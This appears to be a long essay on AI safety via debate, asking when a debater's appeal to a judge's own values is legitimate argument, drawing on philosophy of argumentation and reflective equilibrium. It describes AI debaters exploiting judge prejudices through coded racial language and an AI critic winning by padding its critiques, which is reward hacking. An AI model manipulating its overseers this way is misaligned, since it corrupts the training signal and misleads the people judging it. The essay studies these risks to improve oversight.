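# When appealing to a judge's existing values counts as legitimate argument

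## Debate before a judge, and where the judge's values enter

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set it out in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides who wins. The verdict may guide an action directly or serve as a training signal. In training, the debaters are rewarded for winning and so learn to argue in whatever way wins.

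Many of the questions people might want to ask a debate system depend partly on values, such as whether a patient should accept a risky operation or how a city should divide its budget. A debater can win on such a question by showing that their answer follows from something the judge already cares about. This is often good advice, but it can also exploit the judge's prejudices, and the rules of debate reward both equally.

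### The game and its central claim

The game has five steps. Both debaters receive a question. Each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge reviews the question, answers and statements, and picks a winner. The last step is the payoff, which is zero-sum. The first debater tries to maximize *p*, the probability that the judge picks it, and its opponent tries to maximize 1 − *p*. Because the reward depends only on the judge's choice, any concern for truth has to come from the judge, whom Irving and colleagues would instruct in ordinary language, for instance to choose whoever "said the most useful true thing".

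The debaters in this game don't have to lie because, unlike a trial lawyer with a client, they choose what to argue for and may agree with each other. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate. To save human time, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and having it judge most of the debates. The way one person judges can therefore shape the answers to many questions that person never saw.

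The method rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a photograph of a cat or a dog that only the debaters can see. Alice, who is honest, says that a small rectangle has the cat's green eye at its centre. Bob, arguing for a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to keep adding lies to defend his earlier ones, until the two disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals. If lying is generally this difficult, training should lead towards a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone) in which both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as empirical, and it may hold in some settings and fail in others.

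The photograph game works because it ends in a pixel the judge can check. On a question of value, the closest equivalent is usually the judge's own sense of what matters.

The mathematical version of the game makes this dependence on the judge plain. Replace the judge with a fast program *H* that outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no. In a debate of two statements, Alice says *x* and Bob replies with *y*, and Alice can be sure of winning exactly when

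∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, when some statement of hers about the question *q* survives every possible reply. Longer debates add more alternations. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play and a number of statements that grows polynomially with the size of the question, debate can settle every problem in the class PSPACE: roughly, whatever a computer can solve in a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. *H* alone could settle only the problems that a fast program can solve. That is a large gain, but every line of argument still ends at *H*, and the proof assumes an *H* that is limited without ever being mistaken. Suppose *H* ranks outcomes by a bad value. Perfect play then finds the answer that is best by that bad value, and finds it just as efficiently.

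### Two appeals to what is already in the judge

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no further answer, Bali wins. The judge sees only one line of argument, not every consideration, but the hope is that strong debaters would have taken a better line if there had been one. The example implicitly relies on the judge's values, since Bali takes the lead because the judge likes warmth. It also assumes that the judge can rank pairs of destinations.

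In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) made the judge's values an explicit part of the debate. They imagine a travel assistant that knows what people care about. In one branch of their debate, Alaska's advocate objects that Bali is way too hot, and the opponent answers, "You prefer too hot to too cold." Alaska's advocate then says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, but loses when the opponent points out that it is January.

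The remark about heat looks entirely proper. It is a claim about the judge, who is better placed than anyone to say whether it is true. It is relevant, because a holiday ought to suit the person taking it, and a debater who could not mention the judge's tastes would give worse advice. It also concedes that Bali may well be too hot and explains why that does not decide the matter. The opponent can still reply, as Alaska's advocate does by accepting the preference and disputing the weather.

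In a contrasting case, Irving and Askell warn that an AI system that learns from human approval may exploit people's biases, for example by learning to put policy arguments in "coded racial language to sound more convincing". Such language brings a racial group to mind without naming it. A debater arguing against a new bus line, for instance, might keep mentioning the kind of people it would bring into the neighbourhood. A prejudiced judge would find the case stronger, although the figures on cost and traffic had not changed. The debater need not intend to deceive anyone, because, as Irving and Askell point out, a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from the answers that people say are best.

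Both debaters raised *p* by appealing to something already present in the judge. The first difference one notices is that the remark about heat works when the debater says it outright, while the coded phrase works because nobody says what it means. Irving and Askell rely on a similar idea when they propose a debate version of a hiring experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements with around 5,000 résumés and randomised whether the applicant's name sounded White or African American. The name significantly changed the chance of a response. Irving and Askell suggest that in a debate, an argument against a candidate based on the name might come across as obviously racist and turn at least some judges away from discrimination.

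The natural reply to coded language is to decode it, but that helps only if the judge then sees a fault. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) makes the same point about exposing flaws in general. Some judges will agree with the decoded message. The appeal is then as open as the appeal to heat, so concealment cannot be all that is wrong with it. This is why Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to adjust once someone reveals the bias could end up with unbiased debates, while one who gladly accepts whatever reinforces the bias could end up with debates more biased than the judge was at the start.

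### No answer key

Most debate experiments assess judges by comparing their verdicts with known answers. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people debate questions about short stories that the judge could not read. Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates, against 74% in consultancy, where a single adviser argues for one answer, which is right half the time. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific and technological topics. Human judges went from 41.3% correct before a debate to 57.6% after it, but did not improve with consultancy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model through debate on mathematics problems. The AI judge's verdicts continued to track whether solutions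 were correct for much longer when a critic attacked each solution than when the judge read the solutions alone.

These results are encouraging, but they all concern questions with known correct answers. Kenton and colleagues list "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks for which people most need methods like debate, because these tasks have no correct labels that developers could train on instead.

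A hard factual question has an answer that somebody may find later, but people dispute what would even make an answer to a value question correct, and the debaters may have no better access to that answer than the judge. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues use the term "fuzzy tasks" for tasks that have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. When values are at issue, it is hard even to show that a judgement is flawed, because doing so requires a criterion.

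Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran AI debates on 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions. Without an answer key, they could not compute the judge's accuracy, but they could measure its consistency. When debaters spoke simultaneously and argued both sides in turn, the AI judge's verdicts on the same question agreed 84.5% of the time on average. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs strongly influenced its verdicts. It could also mean that one side was usually easier to defend, a possibility they raise when explaining why the debaters swapped sides. The consistency figure is not enough to separate the two explanations.

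The same difficulty came up in the comments on a post by the UK AI Security Institute, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). The post describes a form of debate that would tolerate a judge who is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions. A reader asked how anyone could verify ε where there are no true answers to compare with. One reply was that teams with more expertise and time can sometimes supply more accurate answers. That may work for a question of medicine or law, but a larger panel that shares the judge's prejudice would only confirm it.

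Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that it is easy to believe in debate about cats and dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They asked whether people would be "convincible away from initially wrong moral sentiments" but did not answer the question. They suggested testing a domain where people answering alone are prone to bias, to see how the bias changes as debates go from one step to two or three. They also worried that people tend to judge an argument by what they already believe. An honest debater's case may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not, and that debater then has to argue from premises the judge does accept, if possible.

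Calling the judge's present sentiments "initially wrong" also assumes that something other than those sentiments makes them wrong. What that could be depends on what the verdict is supposed to settle.

### What the verdict is supposed to settle

A judge deciding a matter of value may be answering any of three questions: what the judge should choose given their own values, what a group the judge represents would endorse, or what is right. How much the remark about heat should count depends on the question. If the judge is choosing a holiday for one, the preference is nearly decisive. If the judge is choosing for a walking club of forty, it is one member's taste, and a debater who wins by appealing to it has answered the first question instead of the second. If the question is whether it is wrong to fly so far for a week in the sun, the preference hardly matters, except as a measure of what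 the judge would be giving up.

A judge's first answer can be wrong by the judge's own lights, as it was for the judge who chose Bali while forgetting about the passport. Irving and Askell allow for such mistakes by defining human values as what moves people's choices "suitably corrected by reflection". Their ideal is reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and judgments about cases fit together.

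They mostly set aside alignment with a group, arguing that aligning an AI system with a single person is hard enough, and they expect disagreements between people and between cultures to persist after reflection. They add that the correct answer can vary by community. In a trust game, where one player hands money to another who decides how much to return, the right amount may differ from one community to the next, and a researcher might learn it by asking previous players what one *should* return. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list "plural and contested values" separately from biased judgement among the bottlenecks in human supervision. That seems right, since a judge free of every bias could still be unrepresentative. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects that the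 standard description of alignment, as making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values, leaves too much undetermined. The description plainly doesn't specify which humans it means.

Irving and Askell distinguish actions that humans consider good from actions that are objectively good. Philosophers dispute whether any actions are objectively good, but Irving and Askell observe that, either way, nobody can yet train toward objective goodness. Debate can be used to pursue what is right only through what judges will accept.

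Training makes it easy to substitute one of these questions for another. A judge who votes for Bali decides where one person goes on holiday. Once that verdict helps train a model to predict verdicts, and the model judges debates for other people, the judge's preference for heat is used in place of theirs.

### Two ways a win can be a failure

A debater's win can be a failure because the argument worked improperly on the judge or because the verdict is wrong, and either can happen without the other. Irving and Askell worry about "tells" in debates between people, such as tone of voice or the extra time needed to construct a plausible lie. A judge who catches a liar by the hesitation gives the right verdict, but the same method would fail against an AI debater that lies without hesitating. Michael and colleagues guarded against this by withholding both debaters' speeches from the judge until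 both were ready. Appeals to values can also produce the right verdict improperly. For example, a coded phrase might lead a prejudiced judge to vote for a sensible transport policy. Rewarding that win in training does lasting harm because it strengthens a habit that would work equally well for a bad policy.

A fair argument can also end in a wrong verdict. Michael and colleagues attributed 46% of the judges' errors in human debates to mistakes by the honest debater, who had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. A judge in that position may properly weigh everything presented and still choose wrongly. A debater might also reason openly and validly from a value the judge sincerely holds, but the value itself might be mistaken.

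In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the critic exploited the judge's preference for long critiques. With no length limit, it wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won on almost every problem. The researchers controlled this with word limits of up to 150 words, but they think debate training will probably produce such exploitation by default unless designers restrict the debaters. In mathematics, they could measure the damage by comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct answers. Debates about values have no such answers to check against, so a debater's wins don't show whether it was right or won through padding or prejudice. Evaluators can only examine the argument itself and how it influenced the judge.

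## What an argument from the judge's own values proves

When a debater wins by appealing to something the judge values, the argument is easier to examine than its influence on the judge, because it has a fixed form. It is an argument from the judge's own premises, which logicians also call an argument *ex concessis*. With a value among the premises, it runs as follows:

1. The judge holds value V.
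2. Facts F obtain.
3. V and F together imply conclusion C.
4. So the judge is committed to C.

The last line is a statement about the judge. It would be just as true if V were a terrible value, because the first line is only the claim that the judge holds V.

### Two exits

What the argument establishes is that V, F and the denial of C cannot all stand together. A judge who sees this has to let one of them go, and logic alone does not settle which. The judge may accept C. A judge who finds C unacceptable has two exits, which are to give up V or to deny F. (The judge can also deny that V and F imply C, but in that case the debater has simply made a mistake and there is nothing to escape from.)

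Suppose a city is deciding whether to close its six branch libraries and spend the money on one large central library. The debater in favour knows that the judge holds V, the view that public money should go where it helps the most people. F is an estimate that the central library would serve a third more people for the same money. If both V and F hold, the city should close the branches.

The opponent may attack the estimate. Perhaps it assumes that everyone who uses a branch will travel to the centre, when many are small children and old people who would stop going. If the corrected figure favours the branches, the judge can keep V and reject C, and V now supports the opponent's side.

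Suppose instead that the estimate holds up. The opponent then mentions that the city also pays for a minibus that takes nine disabled children to school, and that the same money would help far more than nine people if spent on almost anything else. By V, the city should sell the minibus. The judge rejects this, and so doesn't hold V, or at least not as the debater worded it. The case for closing the libraries has lost its premise. The judge might replace V with a weaker value, for instance that numbers count once everybody has a decent minimum, and the debaters would then have to argue over whether that minimum includes a library within walking distance. The judge could also have kept V and agreed to sell the minibus. The argument is equally good either way, and which of two conflicting values should correct the other is a separate question.

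The minibus example also shows why V is hard to word. V implies C if it is a strong rule that settles how to spend money, but a judge can easily give up such a rule once somebody finds a case where it gives an unacceptable result. The weaker claim that helping more people counts in a plan's favour is very hard to give up, but it doesn't imply C. Most of people's values are of this weaker sort. A debater who relies on one needs a further premise, usually left unstated, that nothing else the judge cares about outweighs it, and a competent opponent will look for something that does.

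Judges are also rarely certain of their premises. The logician Richard Whately warned in *Elements of Logic* (1826) that people forget to multiply probabilities. If four in seven of the reports an author heard were true, and the author passes on two in three faithfully, then only 8 in 21 of the author's reports are both faithful and true, although each step was more likely than not. A judge who is 70% confident of V and 70% confident of F, and treats them as independent, should be only 49% confident that both hold. Without independence, a consistent judge must still be at least 40% confident in C (0.7 + 0.7 − 1). C may have other support, but a debater can persuade the judge to accept each premise without making C more likely than not.

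### Arguing *ad hominem*, in the old sense

For most of its history, philosophers called this kind of argument *ad hominem*, meaning that it was addressed to a person's own commitments. The phrase now suggests a personal attack, a meaning that Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, traces to logic textbooks of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

Aristotle's *Topics* describes a contest in which a questioner has to build a case from what the answerer grants. The premises are accepted opinions, those held by everyone, by most people, or by the wise. One use Aristotle gives for this skill is arguing with people from their own convictions. Hitchcock recounts that in the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle separates "absolute proof" from "proof relative to this person". His example is the principle that a statement and its denial cannot both be true. Nobody can derive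 that principle from anything more certain, but one can show a person who denies it that they rely on it whenever they say something definite. Basic values may well be similar, since there is often nothing deeper to derive them from.

Aristotle's answerer could refuse a premise aloud, but in the AI debate game that Irving and colleagues describe, the judge gives no answer until the verdict. The debater therefore has to guess whether the judge holds V, and a judge who does not can object only by voting against the debater. It would probably help to let debaters ask whether the judge accepts the premise and wait for a reply.

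By the seventeenth century, logic textbooks were using the phrase "ad hominem" for arguments from the other person's concessions, on any subject. Galileo applied it to arguments that used premises his opponent accepted, but he himself did not, to reach a conclusion the opponent could not accept. Finocchiaro (2005), in *The Concept of Ad Hominem Argument in Galileo and Locke*, notes that Galileo used the technique very often and that readers have often misunderstood it. He also sees these passages as a sign that some of John Locke's ideas came from Galileo.

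Locke gave the standard definition of this kind of argument in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689): "to press a man with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions". He listed it beside the appeal to authority and the demand that an opponent either accept a proof or find a better one, and held that only a fourth way of arguing, from the foundations of knowledge and probability, brings real instruction. Locke reasoned that if you show me I am wrong, it does not follow that you are right. It may make me readier to receive the truth, but the truth has to come from proofs about the things themselves. Isaac Watts, who wrote a popular logic textbook, likewise defined the argument as starting from the other person's professed principles, "whether the opinions be true or false".

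*John Locke's Practice of Argumentation* (Longaker, 2014) quotes Finocchiaro's answer to Locke that "conditional knowledge is still knowledge". A judge who learns that V and F lead to C has learned something. That seems right, and we can go further for policy debates. The judge in the library debate already held V but had never seen the estimate of visitors. If the estimate is sound, it is the kind of proof from the things themselves that Locke wanted. Locke's complaint then applies only to the part of the argument that rests on V.

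Locke also used the form himself. Longaker's *The Unethical Ad Hominem* gives examples from Locke's dispute with the theologian Jonas Proast. Proast favoured toleration abroad, so that the Anglican religion could spread there, and force at home to promote the same religion. Locke's objection that this was inconsistent was fair, but Proast could have restored his consistency by giving up toleration abroad, which Locke did not want. A debater who points out a conflict among a judge's commitments runs the same risk, because the judge decides how to resolve it.

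### Claiming no more than the judge's commitment

Whately stated more exactly than Locke what such an argument establishes. Its conclusion is "relative and particular". The arguer has shown that "this man is bound to admit" the conclusion, given his principles or conduct, but not that the conclusion is true. Whately's example is a sportsman whose critics call him barbarous for killing hares and trout for amusement. The sportsman asks them why they eat meat. They usually reply that people kill animals for food out of necessity, which Whately considers plainly false, since people can live in good health without meat. He says the real reason is that they enjoy the taste, which they don't like to admit.

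The sportsman's question is a good one, and Whately says it fairly shifts the burden of proof to critics of hunting. They now have to find a relevant difference between killing animals for food and killing them for sport. But the question doesn't show that hunting is innocent. A critic might give up meat and still condemn hunting, and the question doesn't challenge a critic who was already a vegetarian. Hitchcock notes that the logician Augustus De Morgan thought the two cases were not really parallel, which would defeat the argument.

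Whately considers this kind of argument fair as long as the arguer makes it "plainly, and avowedly". It becomes a fallacy when the arguer proves only that one person must accept C and then treats this as proof of C. He even recommends the method for persuading people whose weakness or prejudice stops them from giving a sound general argument its due weight. By this standard, an honest debater whose real reasons rest on premises the judge does not accept may argue from the judge's premises instead, as long as the debater says so.

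Hitchcock thinks even Whately conceded too much by using the word "fallacy". On the definition he borrows from Trudy Govier, a fallacy is a mistake in reasoning that occurs fairly often and tends to deceive. He thinks arguing from someone's commitments is not a mistake, though it is "of limited probative value". In a companion paper, *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* (2017), Hitchcock lists the ways it can go wrong. The debater may credit the judge with a value the judge does not hold, C may not follow, or the debater may claim to have proved C to people other than the one whose commitments they used. He argues that these are misuses of a sound form, and that any sound form can be misused.

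He doubts that people make the last of these mistakes, or are fooled by it, often enough for it to count as a fallacy. He may be right about ordinary conversation, but in AI debate the verdict becomes training data. Suppose a debater says openly, "given that you care most about numbers, you should close the branches", and wins. The training data then contain a question about libraries, two transcripts and a winner. If developers treat the winning answer as correct, they make Whately's substitution themselves, even though neither debater claimed too much.

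### Whether philosophy has anything better to offer

The American philosopher Henry Johnstone (1920–2000) would have denied that these arguments are second best. He held that all valid philosophical arguments are *ad hominem*. If he was right, no other kind of argument would prove more about a question of ethical theory than an appeal to the judge's values does.

The thesis depends on some unusual definitions, which Finocchiaro sorts out in *Valid Ad Hominem Arguments in Philosophy* (2001). Johnstone called an argument valid if it establishes what it claims to establish, which differs from formal validity. His favourite examples are criticisms that turn a position against itself. Sułkowska retells one about pleasure in *Henry Johnstone's Theory of Philosophical Argumentation* (2003). Eudoxus argued that pleasure is the chief good because adding it to any good thing makes that thing more desirable.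 Aristotle, following Plato, replied that a pleasant life is more desirable with wisdom than without it, so by Eudoxus's own reasoning wisdom has as good a claim to be the chief good. The reply has force because Eudoxus was serious about his principle and could not drop it without losing his own argument.

Johnstone thinks that only an argument from inside a philosophical position can work against it, because its holder claims to have already taken all the relevant evidence into account. In Sułkowska's example, an existentialist who puts authentic existence above technological progress can count progress as important only where it serves authentic existence. An opponent who lists the benefits of progress is therefore assuming what the existentialist denies.

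Few judges are like that existentialist. The judge in the library debate cares about numbers, about disabled children and perhaps about old people's walks, and has no system for deciding in advance what can count against what. A debater can point out a consideration that such a judge had overlooked, without having to expose a contradiction.

Finocchiaro raises several objections. One comes from Warren Hockenos, who pointed out that if an argument establishes an inconsistency, the inconsistency is an objective fact, so the argument is about the matter itself after all. Johnstone admitted that objections like this had led him to modify his view. Finocchiaro's main complaint is that Johnstone's thesis fits criticism but not constructive arguments, such as Plato's for the immortality of the soul. Johnstone answered that philosophers who make constructive arguments are arguing from what they themselves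 are bound to admit. Finocchiaro replies that arguing from one's own system is not arguing from somebody else's. He concludes that Johnstone was probably right about valid criticism and wrong about philosophical argument in general.

This matters for debate because the judge has to pick a winner. Aristotle's reply defeated an argument for pleasure, but it did not show that pleasure isn't the chief good, let alone that wisdom is. In a debate between pleasure and wisdom, though, a debater who makes Aristotle's reply may well win a verdict for wisdom that nobody has argued for, and without an answer key the error would look like a success.

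Johnstone's view still has some merit for the most basic values. In a passage Finocchiaro quotes, John Stuart Mill remarks that if people did not already acknowledge happiness as an end, "nothing could ever convince any person that it was so". Even Mill, who was building a theory, had to start from what his readers already cared about.

### Particular and universal audiences

In *The New Rhetoric* (1958), a founding work of modern argumentation theory, Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca use the idea of an audience to explain the difference between binding one person and binding everyone. In their usage, a speaker who aims to persuade claims validity only for a particular audience, while one who aims to convince claims the assent of every reasonable being, which they call the universal audience.

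An appeal to V, made because this judge holds V, is persuasion in that sense. To convince rather than persuade, the debater would have to defend V itself or find a premise that no reasonable person would refuse. Finding such a premise is difficult because those specific enough to decide a policy tend to be ones that reasonable people dispute. Everyone might agree that public spending should do some good, but nobody can conclude from that alone that a library should close.

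Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca knew that nobody meets the universal audience. Each speaker imagines it from what they know of other people, so it varies from speaker to speaker. Longaker, for example, writes of Locke's universal audience and connects it with the rational audience that many Enlightenment intellectuals presumed. A debater trained before thousands of judges would learn which premises most judges accept, but those judges are still a particular audience, even if a very large one. A premise is suitable for the universal audience if reasonable people ought to accept it, and counting the people who do accept it can't establish that they ought to.

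It would be unreasonable to forbid debaters to adapt to their judge. Frans van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser, argumentation theorists at the University of Amsterdam, asked when adaptation goes wrong. They observed that people who argue usually want both to resolve a disagreement reasonably and to win, and they called the attempt to do both strategic manoeuvring. An arguer manoeuvres by choosing which of the available points to make, fitting them to what the audience cares about and choosing how to present them. All of this is acceptable, but the manoeuvring "derails" when the wish to win leads the arguer to break a rule of reasonable discussion. Arguers may not, for instance, treat a premise as agreed when it isn't, stop the other side from questioning it, or refuse to defend it when asked.

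The debater in the library case does nothing wrong by opening with V. But if the opponent has brought up the minibus and the debater continues with "since we all agree that numbers decide", the debater is presenting a disputed premise as an agreed one. Suggesting that only somebody who disliked the city would question V would be an attempt to stop the questioning. This is a practical test because a judge could spot both moves without having any view on libraries.

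The account has two limits when applied to AI systems. It assumes that arguers have some interest in a reasonable resolution, but debaters are rewarded only for winning, so the judge or the opponent has to enforce the rules. The rules also allow appeals to a false value if the judge and both debaters accept it.

### Arguing from a value the debater does not hold

The argument doesn't require the debater to share V. Galileo argued from premises he rejected, and V and F imply C no matter who points it out. Still, there seems to be something false about a person who argues earnestly from a value they don't hold.

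In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), the political philosopher John Rawls described an honest way to argue from another person's values. He was writing about how citizens with different religions and philosophies can all support a constitutional democracy. He thought they should justify fundamental laws to one another from premises that they accept themselves and think others could reasonably accept. But he also allowed what he called reasoning from conjecture, in which we argue from what we believe to be other people's basic doctrines and try to show them that, whatever they may have thought, they can support a reasonable conception of political justice. The reasoning must be "sincere and not manipulative", and we must explain our aim openly and say that we do not assert the premises ourselves.

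Baldwin Wong, a philosopher who defends the practice, cites US senator Bernie Sanders's 2015 speech at the evangelical Liberty University. Sanders presented himself as a secular Jew and argued from the New Testament that Christians should see income inequality as one of the great moral issues of the time. His listeners knew he was arguing from their premises, not his own.

*The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (Schwartzman 2012) defends Rawls's idea against the charges that it is insincere, that it is a kind of cultural imperialism, and that outsiders lack the authority to interpret a faith. Wong and two other philosophers have continued the dispute, and *Further Thoughts on Talking to the Unreasonable*, by Stevens and Clayton, takes up their exchange from the other side. Wong answers the charge of insincerity by saying that speakers must disclose what they actually believe and why they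 are arguing this way, and must be open to changing their own minds.

Stevens and Clayton agree that someone who meets both conditions is sincere, but they worry that the speaker may not seem sincere. Listeners may suspect bias, or find it arrogant for an outsider to explain their faith to them. Disclosure can even make things worse, because a speaker who says that a belief is false and then explains what would follow from it may seem to have little respect for the people who hold it. Schwartzman had suggested that outsiders could establish their credibility by showing that they had studied the faith seriously. Stevens and Clayton reply that such knowledge takes a lot of work to acquire and that some believers will never think it enough. They would leave most of the arguing to people who share the faith.

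That objection is about whether an open conjecture works. It gives no reason to think the conjecture is unfair to the person who hears it, and fairness matters more for a debate judge. An AI debater can easily meet the first of Wong's conditions, for example through a standing notice that both debaters argue to win and that neither vouches for the values it appeals to. Without such a notice, a judge might treat the appeal to V as testimony and infer that numbers probably are what count because such a well-informed system thinks so, which the argument does not support.

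The second condition fits debate poorly, because a debater rewarded for beating its opponent has no incentive to change its mind halfway through. This would be a serious fault in a conversation between citizens, where each might learn from the other. It matters less in a debate, because the judge hears the other side from the opponent. Rawls also permitted less than a debater needs. He allowed conjecture as a way to show people that they could support a just constitution, not as a general method for winning arguments.

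### What the proof is worth for each question

If the question is what the judge should choose given their own values, the "relative and particular" conclusion is what the judge asked for. A debater who shows that C follows from V and F has mostly answered the question. The debater may still be wrong about V or have left out a value the judge would put first, and the opponent should point out either mistake. But the judge can't reasonably object that V might not persuade anyone else, and it doesn't matter whether the debater shares V.

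If the judge is deciding on behalf of a group, the argument is incomplete, because it gives a reason only to people who hold V. Whately's sportsman could silence most of his critics but would have had no answer for the vegetarians. The debater can either show that the members share V, which is a factual claim that needs evidence, or argue with the members one at a time, leading each to C from a different starting point. Rawls held that this second method fails as a public justification of political institutions, however many people it reaches, because it gives citizens no shared basis. That standard looks much too strict for a walking club choosing a holiday. If all forty members have good reasons of their own to go to Alaska, they can go. The standard is more plausible when the group is going to force the result on people, as a city does when it closes a library and goes on collecting taxes.

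If the question is what is right, the argument proves only a conditional: closing the branches is right if V is right and F is true. This is useful because it shows the judge what the conclusion depends on, and anyone who wants to keep V and reject C has to justify doing so. But the debater must now also argue for V, because the judge's acceptance of V doesn't show that V is right. Debaters have long won by answering a question close to the one at issue. Whately takes an example from Thucydides, in which the Athenians debate whether to put the rebels of Mytilene to death. Cleon stirred up their anger and argued that the rebels deserved to die. Diodotus replied that this was beside the point, since the assembly was not sitting as a court and had to decide what would be best for Athens. Even if Cleon's hearers all believed in just punishment and he reasoned correctly from that belief, he would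 have proved only that the rebels deserved to die, which was not what the assembly had met to decide.

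## Which of a judge's reactions count as considered values

Thucydides writes that the Athenians voted in anger to kill every grown man in Mytilene and sent a ship with the order. By the next morning many of them thought the decision cruel, so they met again, heard Cleon and Diodotus debate it, and narrowly reversed it. The Athenians already felt both anger and misgivings when they met again, and a debater could have won by appealing to either. Most of us would say the misgivings were closer to what they valued. It is harder to explain why, because the fact that the misgivings came later doesn't by itself show this.

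Philosophers have proposed several ways to tell a person's values from their passing reactions. An example makes them easier to compare. A hospital revising its rules for liver transplants asks which of two patients should get the one available liver. Both are 52 and would probably gain the same number of years from it. The woman has an inherited disease, and the man has ruined his liver by drinking. The debater arguing for the woman says that people should bear the consequences of their own choices, and the judge agrees at once. The judge's agreement may reflect a considered value, or the judge may simply dislike heavy drinkers and welcome a respectable principle that justifies the dislike.

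### Rawls's filter

In 1951 John Rawls proposed finding moral principles by starting from the judgments most likely to be right. His *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* begins by describing a competent judge, who has normal intelligence, knows the facts of the case, looks for reasons on both sides and tries to allow for their own prejudices. The judge must also imagine every interest at stake and give each the care it would get "if that interest were his own". Rawls deliberately left the judge's beliefs out of this description. He hoped to support principles by showing that competent judges already follow them, and that argument would be circular if judges had to accept the principles to count as competent.

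Competent people sometimes judge badly, so Rawls added seven conditions for a considered judgment. The judge should have nothing to fear and nothing to gain from the verdict. The case should be a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one. The judge should have looked into the facts, heard everybody concerned, and feel certain of the answer. Competent judges should decide similar cases the same way at other times and places. Finally, the judgment should be intuitive, which for Rawls means that the judge reaches it without consciously applying an ethical principle.

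Rawls needed that last condition because he wanted to test principles against judgments, and a judgment derived from a principle can't test it. The judge in the liver case agreed with a slogan about consequences, so Rawls would not yet have had a judgment he could use. A better approach would have been to show the judge the two medical files, without the slogan, and ask who should come first.

By 1971 he had a shorter list, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* sums up as the ability, the opportunity and the desire to make the right decision. The list excludes judgments people make when they are upset or frightened, stand to gain or lose, or hesitate.

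These exclusions are all sensible, but each has a drawback. A seminar handout, *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), points out that moral outrage might track grave wrongs more accurately than calm does, and that ignoring self-interested judgments biases the inquiry against anyone who thinks ethics is about self-interest. Joseph Raz objected to leaving out hesitant judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his point with a person of far-right views who feels some faint pull towards equality and liberty. Excluding whatever this person is unsure of would remove the judgments that reflection might have built on. Similarly, if a judge is firm about blame but only half feels that the drinker has suffered enough, this exclusion would remove the pity before the judge began to reflect.

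Rawls meant the rule about self-interest for conflicts between people. It would make no sense for a judge who is choosing their own holiday.

### Reflective equilibrium, narrow and wide

Filtering supplies only the starting point. Rawls's next idea was to adjust judgments and principles to each other until they fit. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* gives the narrow version as a recipe, which runs roughly as follows:

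1. Collect your moral judgments, both particular and general.
2. Filter them, and keep the considered ones.
3. Propose principles that would explain the judgments you kept.
4. If a principle and a judgment conflict, change one of them.
5. Repeat step 4 until no conflict is left.

Suppose the judge still thinks the woman should come first and explains this by the principle about consequences. The principle also implies that smokers should wait longer for heart surgery, which the judge rejects. The judge could limit the principle to treatments in short supply, or could accept the conclusion about smokers. Any judgment or principle can be revised. On this account, a value counts as considered if the judge still holds it once the revisions stop.

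Narrow reflective equilibrium leaves people close to where they began, so a judge who starts with a prejudice may end with a more consistent version of it. In wide reflective equilibrium, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from elsewhere, such as theories about how far addiction leaves people free to choose. Their views may then change completely, like those of someone converted by reading Marx or Nietzsche. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish this process. T. M. Scanlon, whom the handout quotes, worried instead that a method this wide amounts to the truism that we should consider all the arguments and judge them on their merits.

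Norman Daniels, who did much to develop the wide version, added that a background theory should have some support besides the judgments it is meant to back up. A debater might defend the rule about the liver by saying that heavy drinkers choose freely. If the judge believes this only because they already think drinkers deserve to wait, the theory adds no support, although it will make the case feel stronger.

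Step 4 of the recipe doesn't specify which of the conflicting items should go, so the person has to make whichever change seems more plausible at the time. Rawls left open whether an equilibrium exists for each person, whether there is only one, and whether the starting point or the course of reflection affects where a person ends up. A philosopher working alone can accept that uncertainty, but if the order of the arguments affects where a judge ends up, debaters who are rewarded for winning will learn which order leads to their answer.

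### Wanting to be moved by a desire

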